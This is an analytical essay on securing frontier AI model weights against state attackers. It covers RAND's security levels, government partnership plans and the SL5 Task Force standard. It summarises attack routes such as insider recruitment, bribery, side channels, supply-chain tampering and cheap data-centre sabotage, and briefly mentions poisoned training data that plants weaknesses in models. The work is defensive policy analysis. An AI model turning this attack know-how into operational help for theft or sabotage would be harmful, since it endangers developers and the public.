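# Whether government partnership can make AI model weights secure against top-tier state attackers

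## Model weights, state attackers and what "state-proof" means

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of an architecture, which specifies the computations, and a very long list of weights, which hold most of what training achieved. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, usually keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. Foreign intelligence services have reason to want those weights. Some security researchers argue that developers can protect them against even the strongest services if governments help with buildings, hardware, staff and intelligence. Others doubt that anyone can protect weights that are in daily use, think that only a state could, or expect the burden on a developer to outweigh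 the benefit. The debate is mostly about the United States, where most of the leading developers are based and most of the proposals originate.

### Why one copy is enough

Training is the expensive part of producing model weights. RAND (2024) gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND is an American research organisation, and its report on weight security is the source of most of the subject's vocabulary. Rebuilding such weights independently would also require the training data and the engineering improvements behind them.

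A thief skips all of this and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word). The architecture is hard to keep secret because many employees have to know it, an engineer can leave with it memorized, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Neither requirement is much of an obstacle for a state. Serving a stolen model to many thousands of users would take proportionally more chips, but a state could start running it the day it had the file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that the holder of a weight file can run and adapt the model without doing any research.

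The developer's safeguards do not survive the theft. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can remove that training, as Thiergart (2025) notes in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. The developer also can't watch how a stolen copy is used. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, finds misuse harder to monitor when people hold the weights than when they can reach the model only through its developer's interface. Nor can anyone recall a copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

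Model weights run to terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice or block than copying a document. Most uses of a model also don't require anyone to read the whole file, so a developer can put the weights behind a narrow interface that only returns answers to questions. Algorithmic ideas, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train, are harder to protect because they are far smaller than weights and a short conversation can reveal one.

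### Five attackers and five levels

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) bases its scheme mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Six were government security specialists, six were prominent figures in the information security industry, and 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations and two specialists in insider threats, where people with legitimate access steal or help others steal.

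They used these interviews and the published record to compile a list of 38 ways to gain access to model weights, in nine groups. The methods range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampering with suppliers' products and armed break-in. The team included a method if they found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that have never become public.

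The scheme sorts attackers into five "operational capacity" classes (OC1 to OC5) by the resources behind a single operation, and defines a security level (SL1 to SL5) to defend against each class.

| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | What the matching level should do |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 likely stops amateur attempts. |
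| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 likely stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals. |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with few means but real access | SL3 likely stops crime syndicates and insiders. |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. |
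| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. |

The last two rows matter most here because both describe states. The top cyber powers can run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget, and even the most capable states run only a handful. For the dispute over partnership, a top-tier state attacker is one of those states acting at OC5. SL4 does not secure weights against such an attacker. Brass, commenting online on a plan that asked for "SL4 or higher", says that a developer that stops at SL4 should expect an OC5 attacker to get the weights if that attacker makes them a top priority.

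The jump from OC4 to OC5 shows in the feasibility scores that Nevo and colleagues gave each method, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Reaching into a network with no outside connection scores 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5. Getting the attacker's own candidate hired rises from 3 to 5. Bribery already scores 4 for a crime syndicate. The experts were asked to imagine an average technology company with SL1 protection as the victim, so the scores measure the attacker's reach more than its odds against a hardened site. They may also be too low, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

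RAND's security levels rest on expert judgement, and the interviewees largely agreed only about SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about basics. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to OC5. People with long experience were therefore already split in 2024 over whether state-proof security is possible. RAND's report also largely leaves out governments. It covers what developers can do themselves and mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. A developer whose own government uses its intelligence services against companies at home would face a harder problem.

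### What SL5 asks for

For each level RAND describes a benchmark, a set of measures that it estimates as the minimum for a system at that level. It offers the benchmarks as guidance and disclaims any status for them as a standard. A developer at SL5 has already done everything in SL1 to SL4. That includes hardware limits on how fast data can leave the system, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it. On top of this the SL5 benchmark adds the following:

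- The developer stores the weights on a completely isolated network, behind what security engineers call an air gap, and strictly limits any outside connection to it.
- Engineers add noise and delays to defeat side-channel attacks, in which a spy deduces secrets from timing, power use or stray emissions, and they prove mathematically that key hardware components behave as designed.
- Guards are more numerous than at SL4, nobody enters unsupervised, staff inspect devices rigorously and routinely, and the hardware itself has most of its communication functions disabled.
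- Protection matches what the US government requires for Top Secret and compartmented intelligence.
- Encryption keys have no back-up route: if the developer loses one, nobody can recover it.
- The model takes a constant time to answer, so that response times reveal nothing.
- Software and hardware come only from inside the organisation or from an extremely reliable source.
- Executives and staff who handle sensitive material receive personal protection, and the security team hunts for zero-days, flaws that no vendor has yet found.
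- Security takes strong priority over keeping the service running, to the point of refusing to connect an outside device to fix a critical fault.
- Eight independent layers of security stand between an attacker and the weights, against four at SL4 and two at SL3.

RAND acknowledges a large gap in the benchmark. Complete isolation applies to weights "except for production use", but developers earn their money from production, which means serving customers. RAND thought organisations would need more research and development before they could run production models at SL5. It recommended a new kind of device modelled on the hardware security module, a sealed box that banks and others use to work with a secret key without revealing it. The AI version would hold the weights and output only the model's answers.

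### "Currently not possible"

When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it quoted the RAND report's statements that SL5 is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community" (Anthropic, 2026). The policy is a voluntary framework that ties safeguards to a model's capabilities.

The quotations are accurate. They come from two consecutive sentences at the end of RAND's account of SL5, and the subject of the second is "realizing all SL5 measures". In context, they mean something narrower than they seem to on their own. RAND judged that nobody could then defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. Several of the benchmark's measures therefore had to be developed first, although RAND says it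 left out anything that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. RAND's summary gives five years as an example of how long this development might take. "Currently" meant the middle of 2024, and the obstacle was that the necessary equipment and practices did not yet exist. This supports neither the view that SL5 is unattainable in principle nor the view that a developer could buy it immediately with government approval.

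Anthropic also used the quotation to support a slightly broader claim than RAND's. It argued that safeguards for future models might prove impossible "without collective action", which partly meant action by its competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, gives one of RAND's security levels as an example of a mitigation affected by Anthropic's new argument that some commitments only make sense if other companies match them. But RAND's sentence is only about needing help from intelligence agencies, which a government could in principle give to a single company even if its rivals didn't bear the same burden.

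### State-proof as a probability

"State-proof" is shorthand for SL5, but it is a stronger claim than RAND makes. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations", and the later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* keeps the word "plausibly". This caution is honest, but it makes the claim impossible to disprove.

An informal definition used by people who work on AI safety is more useful because it specifies an attacker, a period and a failure rate. It counts security as state-proof if even a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. This is stricter than "plausibly" but well short of certainty. If successive periods were independent and the odds stayed the same, there would be a 64 to 81 per cent chance that the weights would not be stolen within four years. The same range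 would apply if two equally capable states attacked independently over the same two years.

Two years is a reasonable window because a stolen model loses value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival could train an equally capable model two years after the original's release with about an eighth of the computing power. A theft in the third year would be worth much less than one in the first month, at least to a state with its own chips.

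"Top priority" also needs a definition. If it means one of a state's three most important cyber operations in a given year, the attacker resembles RAND's OC5, which has a billion dollars and a thousand specialists. If it means one of the state's three most important aims of any kind, alongside the survival of the regime, the attacker is far stronger, and SL5 was never meant to stop it. Some sceptics reject the 80 per cent figure even for the weaker attacker, at least for a file that people use every day. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment, and the percentages are a target that someone would have to justify one security measure at a time.

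### Where developers stand

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that nobody states publicly where frontier developers are on RAND's scale. She was then co-leading the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people that aims to give US developers "optionality", the means to switch on SL5 when they need it. She estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, while a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4 and some were much lower. She offered no data, so this is an informed impression. Her remark that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops is more telling, because RAND's benchmark already forbids storage on local devices at SL2.

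Firmer evidence comes from Anthropic, though it is a company's account of itself. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it had activated its "ASL-3" safeguards in May 2025, alone and at reasonable cost. ASL (AI Safety Level) is Anthropic's own scale and covers misuse of a model as well as theft, so ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. In the same announcement, the company treated SL5 as something it might be unable to reach alone, and listed among its goals "moonshot" research projects towards unprecedented information security. This suggests that it is well short of SL5. If Thiergart's estimate was right, most developers were at least two levels below SL5 in 2025, and RAND warns that cost and effort rise significantly with each level.

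### What "government partnership" can mean

RAND's phrase "assistance from the national security community" does not specify how much assistance, and people who agree that developers need government help often mean very different things by it. In the most limited form, an intelligence agency briefs a developer's security team on who is attacking and how. The agency gives up a little secrecy, and the company decides what, if anything, to change. In a more involved form, agencies attack the developer's systems themselves and report what they find. Thiergart proposed that the US intelligence community do this kind of testing. She also proposed funding, cheaper power, or exemptions from building rules as incentives for companies to reach a given security level.

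Heavier forms of partnership change how a company works. A government might vet a developer's staff, or approve its buildings as SCIFs (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities), which are built to US rules for handling highly classified material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about algorithmic ideas, expect that the top levels might need government involvement for such measures. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach SL5, which would make weight security a public project with the developers as participants. In the heaviest form, the state owns and guards the data centre, and the developer's engineers work there under the state's rules.

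These arrangements have little in common except that a government takes part. A briefing helps a company choose which of the eight security layers in RAND's benchmark to build first, but supplies none of them. A state-owned data centre could supply most of the physical layers, but would leave the developer with much less say over its own product. The claim that partnership can make weights state-proof is therefore easier to defend the more the state takes over, but the developer also loses more control. If a developer's weights were stolen after years of threat briefings, that would be evidence against relying on briefings, but would not affect the case for a state-run facility.

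## The case that partnership makes state-proof security achievable

People who think partnership can work mostly accept RAND's judgement that SL5 was out of reach in 2024. They treat it as a list of unfinished jobs, and argue that governments and developers could finish them together. No single author sets out every step, but the main proponents' writings fit together into an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

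1. Weights are large files, and few people need to read them directly. RAND concentrated on weights partly for this reason, and expected frontier models to keep growing.
2. Most of the necessary methods already exist, many of them in classified government work. The problem requires no new fundamental science, argues Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, and contrasts weight security with AI alignment, the unsolved problem of making AI systems do what people intend.
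3. Governments hold the missing pieces. Thiergart thinks that SL5, unlike SL4 and below, requires industry and government to work together.
4. Companies will not pay for SL5 alone, because each would bear only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind rivals that spent less.
5. A joint programme can therefore deliver SL5, provided it starts before the need becomes urgent.

The conclusion is a forecast that could be wrong even if all four premises are true. If a government supplied every missing piece, an attacker with a billion dollars could still get in through a part that nobody had tested. Proponents answer that the programme should build in stages and learn from each one.

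### Nevo's sprint

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from Nevo, first author on RAND's report on weights. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published it in 2025. Nevo thinks the US would still be years from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states if its national security depended on it tomorrow. He wants two White House offices, the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, to coordinate the agencies' work over two to three years. He says each measure would help on its own, so the agencies needn't wait for the White House to organise them.

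The work falls into five areas. Four agencies come up repeatedly: the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends sensitive US networks; CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency; DARPA, which funds military research; and CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Area | Agencies | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Software | NSA with CISA | Give developers better techniques for auditing source code and compiled programs |
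| Software | DARPA | Build tools that replace insecure code without breaking it, and make mathematical proofs of correctness usable by non-specialists |
| Hardware | CISA or CAISI | Run test sites where specialists attack AI hardware |
| Hardware | DARPA and the National Science Foundation | Fund secure chips and protection for whole clusters |
| Hardware | Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security | Trace components from factory to data centre and find weak points in the supply chain |
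| Personnel | CISA with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Design screening for staff with sensitive access |
| Personnel | CISA with CAISI | Advise on access controls and help to install them |
| Facilities | CAISI with the Defense and Energy Departments | Study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible |
| Facilities | Defense or Energy Department | Build pilots, then a full-scale site with the Commerce and Homeland Security Departments |
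| Integrated operations | NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA | Attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, as an enemy would |
| Integrated operations | Intelligence agencies | Collect and share intelligence on threats, and speed up clearances for key industry staff |

The hardware work gives the clearest support for the claim that governments have security technology that developers lack. Nevo wants agencies to license or release technology that resists tampering and suppresses stray emissions. He acknowledges that the US government has kept some anti-tamper technology to itself because it is sensitive, so developers can't buy it. This also makes his plan harder to carry out, because it depends on agencies deciding that AI matters more than their reasons for withholding the technology.

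Nevo also expects that proper screening may require exceptions to employment law, citing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. The quarterly test attacks would be more ambitious than anything a company can buy. Government teams would use unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and would sometimes start with an employee's login details to see what a rogue insider could do. Developers would then have to quickly fix the most serious weaknesses the teams found.

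Nevo puts the facilities in a definite order:

- The feasibility study comes first. It would look at whether existing government or commercial sites could be converted, and would settle construction requirements, legal authority and how to operate the site.
- Small pilot sites come next. They would run trained models (inference) but would not do pretraining, the long first stage of training that needs the most computing power.
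- Full-scale SL5 facilities come last, at a cost Nevo puts in the tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them.

The pilots would let engineers test components and train staff before anyone commits to the expensive stage. They could also handle sensitive work for government clients. Restricting them to inference has another advantage, which Nevo doesn't state. RAND's SL5 benchmark makes an exception to isolation for production use, and an inference pilot would have to deal with that problem directly, though only for a few government clients and not the public.

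Nevo also suggests using the pilots as emergency shelters for models found after training to need the strongest protection. This would help less than it seems, because a model trained in an ordinary data centre has already spent months on weaker systems, and moving it to a shelter does nothing about any copy stolen before the move.

### The Task Force and its draft standard

Nevo's plan is addressed mainly to government, while the SL5 Task Force approaches the same goal from the industry's side. The task force began in March 2025 and is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, leads the task force with Thiergart. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the institute reports about 50 participants and predicts that, on the present path, developers will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

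By March 2026, when the Task Force released version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, it had a core team and a technical track of 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, government security specialists and staff of companies that rent out data centre space. A separate executive track of industry security leaders advised on direction. The people thanked by name include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer; Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's top security officer; Vijay Bolina, formerly Google DeepMind's top security officer; and Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA.

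The Task Force warns that the people it thanks don't necessarily endorse the document, and none of them has committed an employer to building anything. The list is therefore good evidence that developers' security staff take SL5 seriously, but only weak evidence that their companies will adopt it. Government is less well represented, since the only two people listed by a government post, Joyce and a former security chief at the US Agency for International Development, had both left those posts.

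The Task Force wrote the Standard as an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds what is different for a particular use. For example, the catalogue calls for interlocking double doors at locations each organisation chooses, and the overlay requires them at every entrance and exit of the zones that hold protected information. The Task Force chose this form because the catalogue is well tried, many organisations already follow it, and a reader can see at once what SL5 adds. NIST has a separate project to write its own overlays for AI systems.

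Version 0.1 of the Standard has 43 controls in ten families. The largest are system and communications protection, with 11 controls, and supply chain, with nine. The rest cover access, configuration, device identity, physical protection, programme management, personnel, purchasing and system integrity. Some controls are stricter than the government's own rules. Ordinary rules for SCIFs require physically protected cabling only for unencrypted traffic, while the Standard requires it for all traffic that leaves the protected zone from systems that use the weights.

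The 43 controls are only part of SL5. The Task Force has begun with items such as buildings, hardware and a vetted workforce because they take years to put in place. Shielding against stray emissions has to be part of a building's design. Security features have to be in a chip's design before it goes to the factory, so developers must tell chip companies during design what they need. Faster measures, including most of those that already protect secret US military systems, will come in later versions.

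The Standard is meant chiefly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. The Task Force expects such a company to earn more from running its best models internally than from selling access to them. The SL5 network therefore has no connection to outside networks and contains nothing the public can reach. This narrows the claim that state-proof security is achievable, because a developer could follow the Standard fully and still have no approved way to serve ordinary customers with the protected model. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all under SL5.

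### Where the Standard looks to government

The Task Force tried to write rules that a private company could follow, and asks for government help at only a few points, most strongly on vetting. Its draft sorts staff into five tiers, which the Task Force calls the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but it warns that private vetting has inherent limits. Developers may need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information, or new laws before they can screen people well enough to defend against an OC5 attacker.

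The other two requests are milder. The Standard requires links between sites to use commercially available encryption devices certified to a US federal standard. Government bodies and their contractors can use devices that the NSA has certified to a higher level, Type 1, and the Task Force thinks these may be preferable if the government cooperates. The Task Force also says the Trusted Foundry, a government programme of approved chip suppliers, may be useful for some components, but private companies can use it only when they have government contracts.

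Three of the Standard's 43 controls mention government help, and only the one on vetting suggests that SL5 might be impossible without it. This count probably understates the need, because the Task Force was writing for companies and has left out most of the eventual standard. Even so, it shows that the Standard relies on the third premise much less than Nevo's plan does. In Nevo's plan the Defense or Energy Department builds the facility, while in the Standard a developer builds it to government specifications and the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the result.

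### Optionality

Nevo and the Task Force agree that the first goal is to make SL5 an option for developers, and neither asks them to move to it now. Both want the tools to exist even if developers don't deploy them all at once. The Task Force wants a developer to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, with preparations complete by 2028 or 2029.

Proponents prefer preparing for SL5 to adopting it immediately, for several reasons. Strong security slows research, and a developer that adopted it alone would lose ground to its competitors. Nobody yet knows which model will first justify the burden. People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree that the means of protecting it should exist. Nevo claims that preparation does not in itself slow AI progress, and leaves open whether governments should later require SL5, reward it or leave it to companies.

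Nevo's claim is most convincing for research, because a DARPA project on secure software costs a developer almost nothing. The claim is less convincing for the items in the Standard, which were chosen because they take years. A company that wants the option of SL5 in 2029 needs a suitable building, chips with the right features and a vetted team before it knows whether it will use them, so it will have paid for much of SL5 by the time it decides.

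Timing is also a problem. SL5 can't protect weights that have already been stolen, and an attacker who expects a developer to activate it has a reason to strike sooner. An OC5 attacker may also have recruited an employee or tampered with equipment years earlier, and would then already have access when SL5 is activated. Proponents can reply that the weights worth stealing don't exist yet, so a developer only has to activate SL5 before it starts training the model that matters. That reply works if developers can tell beforehand which model it will be, but sometimes they can't, which is the reason for Nevo's emergency shelters.

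The developer decides whether to activate SL5, since under the Standard each organisation sets the capability thresholds above which its models need it. The competitive pressure that stops companies from paying for SL5 would still exist when a company had to make that decision. Having the option ready means a company can no longer claim that SL5 is unavailable, but it gives the company no new reason to want it. A government that had paid for part of the preparation would have a stronger claim to take part in the decision.

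### Which premises evidence could settle

The premise about size is the easiest to check, because any developer can compare the size of a model with the amount of data that has to leave the system in normal use. Developers can also count the staff who need to read the weights directly. The Task Force says its limits on outgoing data work only if protected models are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and that developers will otherwise need different controls. The answer could change as models and uses change, so developers would need to repeat the check.

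Even if the premise holds for weights, it doesn't cover the other things the Standard sets out to protect, including AI research, software, and the data that goes into models and the outputs that come from them. RAND's later report points out that algorithmic ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A partnership could keep every weight file safe and still lose enough research to help a rival train its own model.

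The evidence on whether the methods already exist is mixed. Ten of the 43 controls mainly require developers to apply existing federal guidance on supply chains. The rules for secure rooms date from 2010, and the emissions specification dates from 1992. This supports Ladish's optimism and shows that many of the methods are in public documents rather than classified work. But 11 controls concern AI chips, and the Task Force reports that current commercial products fall short of what it needs.

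Another five controls deal with hostile data, such as training material that an attacker has altered to plant a weakness in the model. The Standard contradicts Ladish fairly directly here. The Task Force calls reliable detection an open research problem, considers the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and thinks breakthroughs are necessary. Ladish was talking about theft, and his claim holds up better if limited to that. But the two threats overlap. If AI models write and review a developer's security code, an attacker who corrupts the models may be able to reach the weights through them.

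Some existing security methods may also be impractical for AI companies. Thiergart thinks that US clearance procedures are too slow for them, that strict compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would move to a remote desert site. She wants to reuse government capacities where they can be adapted and invent the rest. I think this more cautious version of the second premise fits the evidence better, because the government has solved similar problems for organisations that could accept much slower work.

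Outsiders can't check most of the claim that governments have the security capabilities companies lack. Only people with clearances know how much the withheld anti-tamper technology would add, or how much better a government investigation is than a private one at finding a recruited spy. The premise about money is easier to test, because anyone can watch what companies do. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind's published framework recommended only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI's named no specific security measures for comparable models. Companies may do more than they promise, but *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a similar compromise inside them, with security teams wanting stronger protection and trying to get it without slowing development.

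No evidence available today could settle whether partnership makes state-proof security achievable. The Task Force, like RAND, says only "plausibly thwart" and attaches no probability to it. Nevo's quarterly attacks would be the closest thing to a test, but their results would be limited evidence of security. If government teams attacked a facility eight times in two years and failed every time, that record would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a success rate of up to about 31 per cent per attempt, assuming the attempts were independent and equally difficult. A real OC5 operation would also last years, not weeks. A successful attack would be more informative, since it would show the developer what to fix.

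In May 2025, Thiergart thought the effort was about three years late but could still succeed "if we try really hard". She was sure only that it could make attacks much more expensive, which might justify a partnership but would not make weights state-proof.

The Task Force lists its uncertainties openly. Three of them affect the whole design:

- Private vetting may be insufficient, in which case developers would need government involvement.
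- Reliable detection of hostile data may never arrive.
- Long-distance links between sites may be impossible to secure against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Developers would then have to move large transfers on encrypted physical media, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

An appendix adds 14 narrower questions, including whether suitable chips will be available in time and whether California and Illinois law allows the staff monitoring that the Standard requires. The Task Force also doesn't know whether the systems that hold weights need their own rack, room or building, which greatly affects the cost.

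A government could help with several of these questions before building anything. It could advise the Task Force on whether commercial encryption devices are good enough against an OC5 attacker or whether developers need Type 1 devices. It could also compare a company's certification of its own secure rooms with an official inspection of the same rooms, which would show whether self-certification gives any assurance.

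## Three rival views: it will fail, only the state can do it, or it costs too much

Supporters of partnership argue that a government and a developer together have everything needed to defend the weights. Some security specialists think no defence will hold once a top-tier state makes the weights a priority. Others think a government could protect them, but only by taking charge itself. A third group accepts that a partnership might keep the weights safe but objects to its effects on talent and speed or on political power. These groups overlap a good deal, and some of the best evidence for the pessimists comes from people who want a partnership.

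### No defence will hold

Pessimists doubt that anyone can meet the working definition of "state-proof", an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority theft fails over two years. If the risk is constant, this means keeping the attacker's chance of success below 1 per cent a month for 24 months. One former practitioner of formal security says this is impossible against a state that ranks the weights among its three most important aims of any kind, and thinks the only protection at that level is not to create the model. Against an attacker like RAND's OC5, the same critic makes the weaker claim that nobody can reasonably expect to protect a file in use for two years. Only this weaker claim threatens the case for partnership, because the stronger one concerns an attacker beyond SL5's scope.

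Two of the critic's reasons concern the defences themselves. The critic says RAND's list of attack methods leaves out many standard espionage techniques, so a developer could block every method on it and still lose the weights. The critic also says formal security schemes tend to treat security as enforcing a policy, and even flawless enforcement only helps if the policy is right.

The remaining reason, which is the hardest to dismiss, concerns how buyers respond to security advice. An engineer tells a client that only one measure will give the assurance the client wants, but the client refuses it, installs something far weaker and treats the two as equivalent. The critic expects developers to do the same when told they need isolated networks and trusted suppliers. The exception for production use in RAND's own benchmark lends this some support.

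If the necessary measures would shut down ordinary business, a developer that adopts them loses its position to a competitor that doesn't. The critic would rather prepare for the consequences of a theft, but doubts that developers will do that either, because they would have to admit that their defences will probably fail. Most of the preparation would have to happen outside the developer, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. Software companies and public health agencies, for example, would need to be ready for attacks that the model could help with. This work is sensible whoever is right about SL5, but it does little about a rival state that uses a stolen model to speed up its own AI research.

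People who want a partnership concede much of this. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish accepts that advanced state attackers can compromise almost any target. He also infers that victims never detect most of these attacks, because most of the targets on leaked NSA lists never appeared in public reports. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* says that securing an AI project against ordinary cybercriminals is difficult but not extraordinarily so, while securing one against states is "extremely difficult".

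*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on more than 100 interviews, some with people who had run such operations for governments. Its publisher, Gladstone AI, is an American company that works on AI and national security. A former Mossad cyber operative said in an interview that even people who understand cybersecurity and have read the RAND report underestimate how hard SL5 would be. Another operative thought a government could do it, but knew of no ultra-secure project of that size. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) also says the task would require an unprecedented level of security. None of these people claims that SL5 is impossible.

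Ladish is hopeful because compromise is expensive. Finding an unknown software flaw can cost millions of dollars, and an attacker who uses it may lose it as soon as a defender notices, so even the best intelligence services have to choose their targets. This is reassuring for a developer far down a state's list of targets, but much less so for one at the top, because an OC5 operation has up to $1 billion to spend and can keep going after losing many such flaws. Raising the attacker's costs still helps. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that a company's security level matters even if the company can't withstand the top operations, and states run far more operations below the top level than at it.

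Harris and Harris agree with the pessimists that perfect security is impossible. They want defences good enough that an attacker can't get through without revealing who it is, so that the US can credibly threaten to retaliate. They also want the defenders to work with a team that runs offensive operations against foreign spies. The threat of retaliation suits sabotage better than theft, because a wrecked data centre is obvious, while a thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place and may leave no trace.

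They do give defenders a good reason to worry about sabotage as well. A special forces operator estimated that a strike could destroy a key part of a data centre for under $20,000, and the security lead at one site expected recovery to take at least six months. Harris and Harris conclude that $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for that long. Fixing the weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. After such an attack, a developer in a race would have to stop work or move its weights to a less secure site, where they would be easier to steal. RAND's recommendations cover only theft and do not address sabotage as a route to it.

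The pessimists have a stronger case about what developers will adopt than about what is possible. Past refusals are a fair reason to expect companies to weaken SL5, though a government could make the full measures a condition of its help. Nobody has derived the two-year odds from evidence, and at least one expert's estimate is very different.

### Only the state can do it

That expert appears, unnamed, in *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought developers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by about 2027. The expert estimated that even if private companies made an all-out effort on security, China could probably steal such a system's weights if that were its top priority. The expert thought that reducing the chance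 of theft below 10% would more or less require a government project.

The informal definition of state-proof allows a 10 to 20 per cent chance of theft. So this expert thinks a government project could keep the risk below that against a very determined attacker, while the critic from formal security thinks nothing could. Neither explains how they reached their view. Aschenbrenner also doesn't say what period the expert's figure covers, which matters because a 9 per cent risk per year is a 17 per cent risk over two years.

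Aschenbrenner argues that companies can't threaten employees with prison for leaking secrets and have no authority to vet them as intensively as a government can. They also lack the physical security of a military base and the NSA's knowledge of how states attack. In a companion essay, *The Project*, he concludes that if Chinese intelligence made the weights its top priority, it would be "probably impossible for a private company" to protect them. He also sets severe conditions for keeping them secure. Researchers would work inside a SCIF and accept limits on their freedom to leave, and more than one person would have to approve any code before it ran. The data centres that serve a finished model, which he thinks people underrate as targets, would need the same protection as those that train it.

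However, he thinks companies could resist ordinary economic espionage by themselves, and points to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour. He also does not think a government project has to mean nationalisation. He compares it to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and expects a joint venture between AI developers, cloud companies and the government. In a podcast interview that *Control Plane* quotes, he said that, at a minimum, intelligence agencies should run security for the developers, which many people would call a partnership.

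He also answers the pessimists by arguing that the attacker's effort changes over time. In 2024 he thought the Chinese state had not yet understood what AGI would mean, so defenders only had to improve faster than the espionage intensified. This works if they start early and the attacker's interest grows gradually, but not if a state planted its agents before it decided that the weights were its first priority.

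Aschenbrenner relies on the history of the atomic bomb, which only partly supports his conclusion. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check against, so the German programme turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed it. But the secrecy that mattered came from scientists persuading one another, more than a year before the American government launched its full-scale effort in December 1941. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that officials had been slow until then. Keeping a paper out of a journal is also very different from keeping spies out of a building, so the episode is weak evidence about OC5 either way. According to *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, most military technologies don't resemble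 the bomb project, and the comparison depends on finding a hard step that the US could stop China from reproducing.

Harris and Harris share many of his fears. Insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and the pair judge that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. They suspect that some states can read electromagnetic leaks far better than the public record suggests, perhaps well enough to extract weights directly. Only intelligence agencies, with help from industry, could estimate how large that threat is. One former military security specialist wouldn't consider an AI chip state-proof unless the NSA or CIA had helped design it. Harris and Harris also want an entirely new site, because several teams had provisionally concluded that nobody could upgrade an existing data centre to this level of security.

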